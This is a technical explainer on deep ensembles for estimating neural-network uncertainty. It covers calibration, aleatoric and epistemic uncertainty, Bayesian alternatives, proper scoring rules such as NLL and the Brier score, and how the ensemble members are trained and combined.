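# Deep ensembles: the 2017 method for estimating a neural network's uncertainty, its rivals, and what disagreement between its members measures

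## Background: why a neural network needs to report its uncertainty

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks, called members, that share one design and one set of training data but start from different random weights. The ensemble prediction is the equal-weight average of the members' predicted probabilities. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), three researchers at DeepMind, proposed the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* to estimate how uncertain a network's predictions are. The method is usually dated to 2017, when the paper appeared at a conference. The average serves as the forecast, while the members' disagreement, the amount by which their predictions differ on a given input, often serves as a sign of what the networks have failed to learn. Evidence that the average is a good forecast does not establish that disagreement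 measures this ignorance.

### Predictive distributions

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output using a large number of adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. An output that gives probabilities over all the possible answers is called a predictive distribution.

A classifier chooses among a fixed list of K classes. Its last layer produces one unbounded score per class, a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to one:

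$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The network's answer is "cat", and its confidence is 0.665.

A regressor predicts a quantity, such as a price or a distance. The usual design gives a single value and no indication of how far off it may be. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead used a network with two outputs, a mean and a variance, which together define a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) over the possible values. For a house price, a mean of £300,000 with a standard deviation of £20,000 puts about 95% of the probability between £260,000 and £340,000. Because the variance is an output, it can change from one input to the next. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gives the example of judging depth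 from a photograph. A textured scene with strong perspective lines should allow a confident estimate, unlike a picture of a blank wall.

These probabilities matter most when decisions depend on them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. If a self-driving car's network has low confidence about whether the road is clear, the car should rely on its other sensors for braking, and if a diagnostic network has low confidence, it should pass the case to a doctor. Both safeguards work only if confidence is low when the network is wrong. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) warns that a model that is 95% confident in the wrong class gives false assurance and may go unquestioned. Kendall and Gal cite the first death involving an assisted driving system, in May 2016, when the perception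 system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They argue that the system might have made a better decision if it had assigned high uncertainty to that prediction.

### Calibration, dataset shift and out-of-distribution inputs

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence p:

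$$P(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

With finite data, researchers can only approximate the check. To compute a common summary, the expected calibration error, they sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. A value of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

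Calibration is separate from accuracy. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. Calibration is also a property of many predictions taken together, so a patient cannot use it to judge how reliable her own test result is.

Guo and colleagues found that large modern networks tend to be overconfident, with an average confidence well above their accuracy. They don't claim to know the cause, but they describe a plausible mechanism. The standard training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower this loss by pushing that probability closer to 1. Confidence then keeps rising, even if accuracy on new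 examples does not.

A network can also be well calibrated on one body of data and badly calibrated on another. This can happen under dataset shift, when the data used to test a model differ from the data used to train it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate dataset shift with a coin. After a long run of tosses, an observer can estimate the coin's bias with a margin of error. If somebody then swaps the coin, the estimate and its margin no longer apply, and the observer can't tell this from the earlier tosses.

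An out-of-distribution input is one unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a network trained to recognise the digits 0 to 9 receives a picture of a letter. It cannot answer "none of these", because its ten probabilities must add up to one. Ideally it would spread the probability evenly, but ordinary training contains no examples that would teach it to do so. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, describe how a function that fits the training points well may keep increasing outside their range. Softmax then converts the large value into a probability close to 1, even though there are no training data nearby to support it. They therefore warn against interpreting a softmax output as the model's confidence.

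### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A probability of one half can reflect two quite different states of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman again use coins. One coin is known to be fair. The other has an unknown bias, so that its chance α of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. For the fair coin the probability of heads is 1/2. For the unknown coin it is the average over all the possible biases:

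$$\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \frac{1}{2}$$

The uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness or ambiguity in the outcome itself, given the input. The uncertainty about the other coin is partly epistemic, meaning it comes from not knowing which model of the coin is right, and evidence can change the prediction. After eight heads in ten tosses, the probability of heads has risen to 3/4 for the unknown coin but is still 1/2 for the fair one.

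Someone who has to bet once on the next toss can ignore the distinction. It matters when they can wait, decline, or collect more data, because more tosses would help them estimate the unknown coin's bias, while the fair coin's is already known. The final probability doesn't show the distinction, because averaging over the possible biases removes it. Averaging an ensemble's predictions has the same effect. The average is 1/2 whether all its members predict 1/2 or half predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, so only the disagreement between members distinguishes the two cases.

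Whether uncertainty is aleatoric also depends on how much information the input contains. Two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when a second is added, so the extra measurement can remove uncertainty that had seemed random.

Researchers disagree about how to define epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal describe it as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data", but Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list contradictory definitions in current use. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds the whole vocabulary incoherent. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that Kendall and Gal's definition conflicts with the standard way of measuring epistemic uncertainty.

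### The alternatives available by 2017

Most research on uncertainty in neural networks had followed the Bayesian approach, which treats the weights themselves as unknown. A Bayesian neural network begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights w before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data D to give the posterior, which favours weights that explain the data well:

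$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

To make a prediction, the method averages the predictions of all possible networks, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

This is the same calculation as for the unknown coin, with networks in place of biases. When the networks that remain plausible predict different things, the result spreads out. But computing p(D) requires a sum over every possible setting of the weights, which nobody can carry out for a network of useful size, so in practice every Bayesian neural network relies on an approximation.

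Variational inference approximates the true posterior with a simpler distribution, adjusted to be as close to the posterior as its form allows. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) presents a version called Bayes by Backprop, which gives each weight its own Gaussian. The network must learn a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters. At each training step, the algorithm draws a random value for each weight, measures how well the resulting network fits the data, adds a penalty for straying from the prior, and updates the means and standard deviations. The method treats the weights as independent of one another, although they may be dependent in the true posterior.

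Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples instead of using the simple formula. It moves through the space of possible weights by a rule that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and it averages the predictions of the networks it visited. Radford Neal applied the idea to neural networks in 1995. In 2011 Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh adapted it to large datasets by adding a measured amount of noise to ordinary training steps. Gillis and Trappenberg judge that these methods are more faithful to the true posterior than variational inference, but require a lot of computation and are sensitive to their settings.

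*Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015) presents a third method. It also keeps one Gaussian per weight, but it draws no random samples. It passes probabilities forward through the network, and at each layer it replaces the exact distribution of the outputs, which would be too complicated to track, with Gaussians of the same mean and variance. It then computes the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct value, and sends the gradients backwards to update the mean and variance of every weight.

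Lakshminarayanan and colleagues raised two objections to the Bayesian approach as it was practised. First, the quality of its uncertainty estimates depends on how crude the approximation is and whether the prior is sensible, and researchers often choose priors for convenience. Second, Bayesian networks were harder to program and slower to train than ordinary ones.

Monte Carlo dropout avoids most of that work. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step, to stop it from fitting the training data too closely. It is normally turned off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on. They ran the same input through the network many times, with different units missing each time, then averaged the outputs to get the prediction and used the variation among them to estimate uncertainty. They also justified the procedure in Bayesian terms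 by showing that training with dropout amounts to variational inference in a related probabilistic model, a deep Gaussian process. Anyone with a network already trained with dropout could use the method without changing the network. Each prediction requires many runs instead of one, though they can be done in parallel.

Temperature scaling is simpler still. Guo and colleagues took an ordinary trained network and divided all its logits by a single positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 softens the probabilities. With T = 2, the logits of 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186 instead of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network's answers and accuracy do not change. The user chooses the T that gives the highest probability to the correct answers on labelled examples held out from training,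 a search that takes a fraction of a second. The same T applies to every input, and the method relies on later data resembling the held-out examples, so dataset shift can undo its benefit. It also produces only a single predictive distribution, which cannot distinguish the fair coin from the unknown one.

Ensembles were much older than any of these except the earliest Bayesian work, but researchers valued them for their accuracy. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, showed that combining several similar networks could reduce the error that remained on new data after careful tuning of a single one, and ensembles later became common in machine-learning contests. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues observed that Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly removes units from a network, also creates a kind of ensemble, whose members share weights. They found this interpretation more plausible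 than the Bayesian one when the user fixes the dropout rate in advance, since any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data. If averaging was what made dropout work, separately trained networks were worth testing too. To their knowledge, they were the first to study ensembles of neural networks as a source of uncertainty estimates and compare them with the leading approximate Bayesian methods.

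## Proper scoring rules: how a probabilistic prediction is graded

To compare ensembles with Bayesian methods, researchers have to grade predicted distributions without knowing the correct ones. A test photograph may be labeled "cat", but the test data don't include the probability that a photograph like it shows a cat. Researchers therefore use a scoring rule, a function that takes a predicted distribution and the actual outcome and returns a number, which they average over many test examples.

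Meteorologists worked on this problem long before machine learning. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, described forecasters "playing the system" in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It was often easier to work out which forecast would earn a good mark than to work out the weather. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. The same requirement applies to neural networks, because training changes the weights in whichever direction improves the score. If exaggerated probabilities score better than accurate ones, training will produce them.

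### The definition

Let q be the true distribution over K classes for some input, p the distribution the network reports, and ℓ(p, k) the penalty when class k occurs. The expected penalty is

$$L(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\, \ell(p,k)$$

The scoring rule is proper if reporting the truth is never worse on average than reporting anything else, so that L(q, q) ≤ L(p, q) for every p and q. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the same definition with the sign reversed, because it treats scores as rewards. If a forecaster does not know q, she can replace it with her own belief, and the definition then implies that reporting that belief gives her the best expected score.

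Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7, and a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to the weather that occurred. An honest report of 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. A report of 0.9 scores 0.66, and a report of 1 scores 0.70, so she does best by claiming certainty. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 0.7 and 0.9 both count as predicting rain and are right 70% of the time.

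### The log score and the Brier score

The negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called the log score, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the class that occurred:

$$\ell_{\text{NLL}}(p,k) = -\ln p_k$$

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that ordinary classifiers already train on a proper scoring rule, because their usual loss, softmax cross-entropy, is the negative log-likelihood (NLL). For regression, they use the NLL of a Gaussian.

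The proof that NLL is proper rests on Gibbs' inequality. For any positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = p_k/q_k and summing over the classes that can occur gives

$$L(q,q) - L(p,q) = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} \;\le\; \sum_k q_k\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k}-1\right) = \sum_k p_k - \sum_k q_k \;\le\; 0$$

The last step holds because the q_k sum to one and the p_k sum to at most one. Equality requires p_k = q_k for every class, so NLL is strictly proper.

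The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others:

$$\ell_{\text{Brier}}(p,k) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} (p_j - \delta_{jk})^2$$

Here δ_jk is 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise. Class j occurs with probability q_j, so its expected contribution is q_j(1 − p_j)² + (1 − q_j)p_j². Expanding and regrouping gives

$$L(p,q) = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)^2 + \sum_j q_j(1-q_j)$$

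The forecaster controls only the first sum, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper too. With a true chance of rain of 0.7, both scores favour the honest report:

| Reported chance of rain | NLL if rain | NLL if dry | Expected NLL | Brier if rain | Brier if dry | Expected Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
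| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.50 |

The report of 0.9 does better on rainy days, but it loses more on dry days than it gains.

Even the honest forecaster has an expected NLL of 0.611 and an expected Brier score of 0.42, because the weather is uncertain. Gneiting and Raftery call this unavoidable part the entropy, and the amount a wrong report adds to it the divergence. For the Brier score the divergence is the squared distance between p and q, and for NLL it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of q_k ln(q_k/p_k). Since the entropy depends on the task, an NLL of 0.6 may be excellent on one dataset and poor on another. Scores are directly comparable only when the forecasts concern the same cases.

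Under a proper scoring rule, predicting the true distribution gives the best average score over outcomes drawn from that distribution. A network trained with such a rule can still overfit its training examples, which can produce the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues described. Researchers therefore compute the scores on examples held out from training.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

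A single Brier score combines several qualities of a forecast. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated them in 1973, and Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short derivation. The derivation is easiest to follow for a yes-or-no event, where meteorologists usually score only p, the probability of "yes". The score is then (p − y)², half the two-class sum above, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

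Suppose a forecaster makes N forecasts using a limited set of values P_1, P_2 and so on. She issues the value P_j on n_j occasions, and the event follows on a fraction f_j of them. Its overall frequency, the base rate, is b. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}(P_j - f_j)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}(f_j - b)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

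Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate occasions when the event is likely from those when it is not, and a higher value is better. The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate, not on the inputs, so it is the same for every forecaster and is not an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

Two forecasters predict the probability of rain on each of 100 days, 30 of which turn out to be rainy. The first says 0.3 every day. The second says 0.9 on 40 days, and it rains on 24 of them. She says 0.1 on the other 60, and it rains on 6 of them. The second forecaster is overconfident, since it rains on only 60% of the days when she gives a 90% chance.

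| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.210 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.060 | 0.21 | 0.186 |

The overconfident forecaster scores better because her forecasts carry information about which days will be wet. Siegert shows that reliability and resolution are also differences between scores, and that uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast. If she replaced every 0.9 with 0.6, her score would fall by 0.036 to 0.150, and that improvement is the reliability term. The resolution term is the difference between 0.150 and the base-rate forecaster's 0.210.

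In 2017, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues took lower NLL and Brier scores as a sign of well-calibrated uncertainty, but better resolution also lowers both scores. In their test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 18.7% with ten. The scores improved too, but some of that improvement may come from more accurate classification rather than better calibration.

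Neural networks rarely output exactly the same probability twice, so researchers group similar predictions into bins, and the three terms of the formula then add up only approximately to the score. Jochen Bröcker proved in 2009 that every proper score, not just the Brier score, splits into three such terms, and *V-ECE* (2026) calls the reliability terms "proper calibration errors".

### Why expected calibration error is not a proper score

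Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, is not one of these terms. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that it doesn't correspond to any proper score. A model can therefore get a perfect result without making useful predictions. The forecaster who always says 0.3 answers "dry" with a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, so her expected calibration error is zero. The other forecaster has an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.78, so her error is 0.12. Expected calibration error favors the first forecaster, while the Brier score favors the second. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that a classifier can also reach zero by ignoring its input and always returning the overall class frequencies.

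On a finite sample, reporting the true probabilities can even increase the measured calibration error. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which each person's true probability lies between 1/3 and 2/3. The error is computed without bins, so only identical predictions are grouped together. If a forecaster reports the true probabilities, almost every prediction is different and forms its own group. The observed frequency in each group is then 0 or 1, at least 1/3 away from the prediction. If she says 0.5 for everyone, all the predictions form one group, and her error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

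Bins reduce this problem, but Hartline and colleagues show that some incentive to report a constant remains. They also construct a calibration measure whose value is lowest, on average, when the predictions are the true probabilities. It splits the predictions into two groups at a random boundary, squares the total gap between predictions and outcomes in each group, adds the two squares, and averages this sum over all the boundaries.

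The version without bins can also jump after a tiny change in the predictions. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives an example with two equally common inputs, where an event never happens for the first and always happens for the second. Predicting 0.5 for both gives an error of zero. Predicting 0.49 for the first and 0.51 for the second is slightly more accurate, but it separates the inputs into two groups and raises the error to 0.49.

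Ovadia and colleagues still report expected calibration error because it is popular and intuitive. A very high value indicates a problem, as *JUCAL* also acknowledges, but a low value is informative only alongside a proper score, which would reveal a loss of resolution.

### Where NLL and the Brier score differ

Every strictly proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but two such rules can rank the same pair of wrong distributions differently. Since every real model is wrong to some degree, the choice of rule can change how models rank.

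NLL has no upper limit. Giving the correct class a probability of 0.01 results in an NLL of 4.6, a probability of one in a million results in 13.8, and a probability of zero results in infinity. In a two-class test with 100 examples, if the probability one prediction gives the correct class falls from 0.01 to one in a million, the average NLL rises by 0.092 and the average Brier score by only 0.0004. A few very confident errors can therefore dominate a comparison of NLL. Ovadia and colleagues list this as NLL's drawback.

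The Brier score has the opposite weakness, because it depends on absolute differences between probabilities, which are small for rare events. *The problem with the Brier score* considers an event with a true probability of 1/10. A forecast of 0 gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1/4, even though it treats a possible event as impossible and its expected NLL is infinite. A forecast of 1/10 still beats both, so the article goes too far in concluding that nobody should use the Brier score to choose between forecasts. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) accepts that the score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

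The effect can be large when a test mixes rare and common events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate of the common ones has an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the common ones, averages about 0.1, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

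Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Mark Schervish that explains both weaknesses. Suppose a council should close a road whenever the probability of a flood exceeds some threshold c, which depends on the losses from closing it needlessly and from leaving it open in a flood. A proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of the losses from such decisions over all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while NLL uses the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. Under NLL, a threshold of 1% therefore counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. This makes NLL suitable for decisions that depend on small probabilities, but also sensitive to extreme errors.

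NLL uses only the probability of the class that occurred, while the Brier score also depends on how the prediction divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. If the correct class has a probability of 0.5, the Brier score is 0.5 when a single wrong class has the other half, and about 0.25 when hundreds of wrong classes share it equally.

### Two ways of writing the Brier score

Published Brier scores follow different conventions. Brier's original formula adds the squared differences over the classes, as above, and runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in a wrong class. Gneiting and Raftery use the same sum. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide it by the number of classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they report 0.000317 for one network and 0.000275 for an ensemble of ten, which would be 0.317 and 0.275 in Brier's form. Dividing by a constant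 doesn't change how the methods rank or the ensemble's relative improvement of 13%.

Ovadia and colleagues, who compared uncertainty methods under dataset shift, print a Brier score formula that divides by the number of classes, but their tables do not follow it. For distorted ImageNet images, the tables give a median score of 0.733 for one network and 0.667 for an ensemble. With 1,000 classes, the divided score cannot exceed 2/1,000, or 0.002, so these values must be undivided sums. Their results on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, must also be undivided, because the median for one network is 0.425 and the divided score cannot exceed 0.2.

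Taken at face value, the printed formula would make the 2019 networks look thousands of times worse than those of 2017. Even after conversion, 0.317 and 0.733 are not comparable, because the 2019 figure comes from distorted images and a different network. The 2019 tables also list the CIFAR-10 quartiles for NLL in reverse order, giving one network a 25th percentile of 2.356 and a 75th percentile of 0.578.

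### What the scores cannot grade

An ensemble's NLL, Brier score and expected calibration error depend only on its members' average prediction, so two ensembles with the same average get the same scores, however much their members disagree. A good score is evidence that the average is a good forecast, but it doesn't show whether a division of the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts is correct.

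Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether a different penalty could do this. They consider a forecaster who reports a distribution over possible distributions, such as "the chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1". Call her true belief Q and her report R. Her expected penalty is

$$\sum_k \bar{p}_k\, \ell_2(R,k), \qquad \bar{p}_k = \mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}[p_k]$$

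This formula depends on her belief only through its average. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias both expect heads with probability 1/2, so any given report has the same expected penalty for both of them. Therefore, no penalty can make honesty the unique best choice for each. Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to the data, which contain outcomes but not the probabilities behind them. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty appears to require a prior, and that the choice of prior will affect how much uncertainty the learner reports.

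Their argument covers penalties that use one outcome at a time. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, graded predictions of several outcomes together. They compared a fair coin with one that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Both give heads with probability 1/2 on one toss, but the chance of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the first and 1/2 for the second. An ensemble's joint probability for several outcomes is the average of its members' joint probabilities, so disagreement between members does affect it.

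Osband and colleagues tested this on artificial problems with known true probabilities, measuring how far each method's predictions diverged from the truth, so lower scores are better. On single inputs, a deep ensemble scored 0.128 and one network scored 0.129. On ten inputs at once, the ensemble scored 1.356 and the one network 1.367, so disagreement between the ensemble's members brought no clear benefit. A variant that added a fixed random function to each member scored 0.129 on single inputs and 1.015 on ten at once, an improvement that does not appear in the usual one-input scores.

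## How the members are trained and combined

Apart from their random starting weights, the members of a deep ensemble differ only in the order in which they go through the training examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues set out the procedure as a short algorithm:

1. Choose a network that outputs a probability distribution, and use a proper scoring rule ℓ as its training loss.
2. Give each of the M members its own random starting weights θ.
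3. For each member separately, draw a random batch of training examples.
4. Optionally, make an adversarial copy of each example by shifting its input slightly in a direction that raises the loss.
5. Adjust the member's weights to lower the loss on the batch and on any adversarial copies, then return to step 3 until training ends.
6. To make a prediction, run the input through every member and average the predicted distributions with equal weights:

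$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{\theta_m}(y \mid x)$$

For a classifier, the last step averages the members' softmax probabilities. If two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to a class, the ensemble's probability is 0.7. Averaging the logits instead would give 0.75 in a two-class problem. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) notes that averaging probabilities is far more common.

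The members never interact, so they can train at the same time on separate machines. Boosting, an older way of building ensembles, has to train its models one after another. However, Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, point out that computation and memory grow in proportion to the number of members, M, since each needs its own training run, stored weights and pass over each new input. The recommended default is M = 5. On ImageNet, going from one network to five lowered the NLL from 0.959 to 0.809, while adding another five lowered it only to 0.789.

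### Adversarial training

Step 4 uses the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed as a way to make classifiers more robust. An adversarial example is an input that looks almost the same as a training example but that the network gets wrong. The method looks for one with the formula

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓℓ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every input value moves by the full ε, up or down. Suppose an input has three values with gradients of 0.3, −0.02 and 1.5, and ε is 0.01. The values shift by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, and the loss rises by about 0.01 × (0.3 + 0.02 + 1.5) = 0.018. The member then trains on the shifted input with the original label. By default, ε is 1% of each input value's range, or 2.55 for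 a pixel that runs from 0 to 255.

Adversarial training was meant to smooth the predictions, so that a tiny change in the input would not produce a very different distribution. Ideally the network would train on shifts in every direction, but an input with D values has 2^D combinations of up and down shifts. Adversarial training instead uses the gradient to find a direction in which the loss is high, which a random shift may miss.

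On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial training improved accuracy, NLL and Brier score at every ensemble size, and it did better than random shifts. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it helped a single network a little, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested that adversarial training may change little when the classes are already well separated, but were not sure this was the reason.

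Adversarial training made almost no difference on most of the regression data reported here. For a single network, it changed the NLL from 2.55 to 2.57 on the Boston housing data and from 1.61 to 1.51 on the Energy data, but it clearly worsened the NLL on data from a naval propulsion plant, from −5.65 to −4.08. (The NLL can be negative in regression because a probability density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.) Lakshminarayanan and colleagues concluded that adversarial training was not strictly necessary, and later researchers mostly omit it. For example, the members that Abe and colleagues trained differ only in their starting weights and the order of their batches, and Thuy and Benoit describe the method without an adversarial step.

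### Why each member trains on all the data

Ensembles of decision trees traditionally get their variety from bagging, which trains each model on a different bootstrap sample. To make one from N examples, the user draws N times at random and puts each example back after drawing it, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a given example appears at least once is

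$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^N \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.632$$

Bagging trains each member on a bootstrap sample, which is drawn with replacement from the training set. If the training set has 1,000 examples, a bootstrap sample of the same size contains only about 632 distinct ones. Bagging suits models that would otherwise come out identical, such as those whose loss has a single minimum. A neural network's loss has many minima, so random starting weights already produce different members. Bagging adds variety but leaves each member fewer distinct examples to learn from.

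Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made performance worse. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015) had earlier compared ensembles whose members differed in their starting weights, their bootstrap samples, or both. Bagging gave lower ensemble accuracy than random starting weights alone, and the individual members were worse too. Lee and colleagues attributed this to bootstrap samples containing fewer distinct examples.

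That explanation may be incomplete. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found no benefit from bootstrapping over simpler methods. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, avoided losing data by giving every example a random positive weight. They trained several networks on each reweighted dataset to separate the disagreement due to the data from the disagreement due to the randomness of training, and found that the randomness of training accounted for most of the total.

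Because every member is trained on the same data, their disagreement cannot show how the predictions would have changed with a different sample. For regression, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes tried to account for this with a parametric bootstrap, which keeps all the inputs and simulates new outcomes from a fitted model (*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, 2022). Their version improved the ensemble's confidence intervals without making its predictions less accurate.

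### Learning a variance for regression

A network trained with squared error, the usual loss for regression, does not learn to predict a variance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore use a network with two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), a design they took from David Nix and Andreas Weigend's 1994 work. A variance must be positive, so they pass the second output through the softplus function, log(1 + e^z), and add a small minimum variance, such as 10⁻⁶, for numerical stability.

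The Gaussian density for the outcome y is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2(x)}}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}\right)$$

Taking minus the logarithm gives the loss:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}$$

The first term penalises a large variance, and the second penalises an error that is large compared with the variance. If the predicted mean is off by 2, the loss without the constant is 2.00 for a variance of 1, 1.19 for a variance of 4 and 1.51 for a variance of 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, which is 4 here. The network can therefore learn a variance even though the training data contain only outcomes.

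With many outcomes per input, the loss separates noise from error only if the mean is right. Let the outcomes at some input have a true mean m and a true variance s². The expected loss, again without the constant, is

$$\frac{\log\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{s^2 + (m-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

For any given μ, the variance that minimises this is σ² = s² + (m − μ)². The overall minimum is at μ = m and σ² = s², as a proper scoring rule requires. But while the predicted mean is still wrong, the learned variance includes the squared error of that mean as well as the noise, so a large variance does not always indicate high aleatoric uncertainty.

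### Combining the Gaussians

Averaging M Gaussian densities gives a mixture, whose mean μ\* is the average of the members' means. To find its variance, note that the variance of any distribution is the average of y² minus the square of the mean. For a single member the average of y² is σ²ₘ + μ²ₘ, so

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\left(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right) - \mu_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{average learned variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

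The table shows two ensembles of five members, each with a learned variance of 0.25.

| Members' means | Ensemble mean | Average learned variance | Disagreement | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| −2, 0, 1, 3, 3 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 3.60 | 3.85 |

Both ensembles predict 1.0, but the standard deviation is 0.52 for the first and 1.96 for the second.

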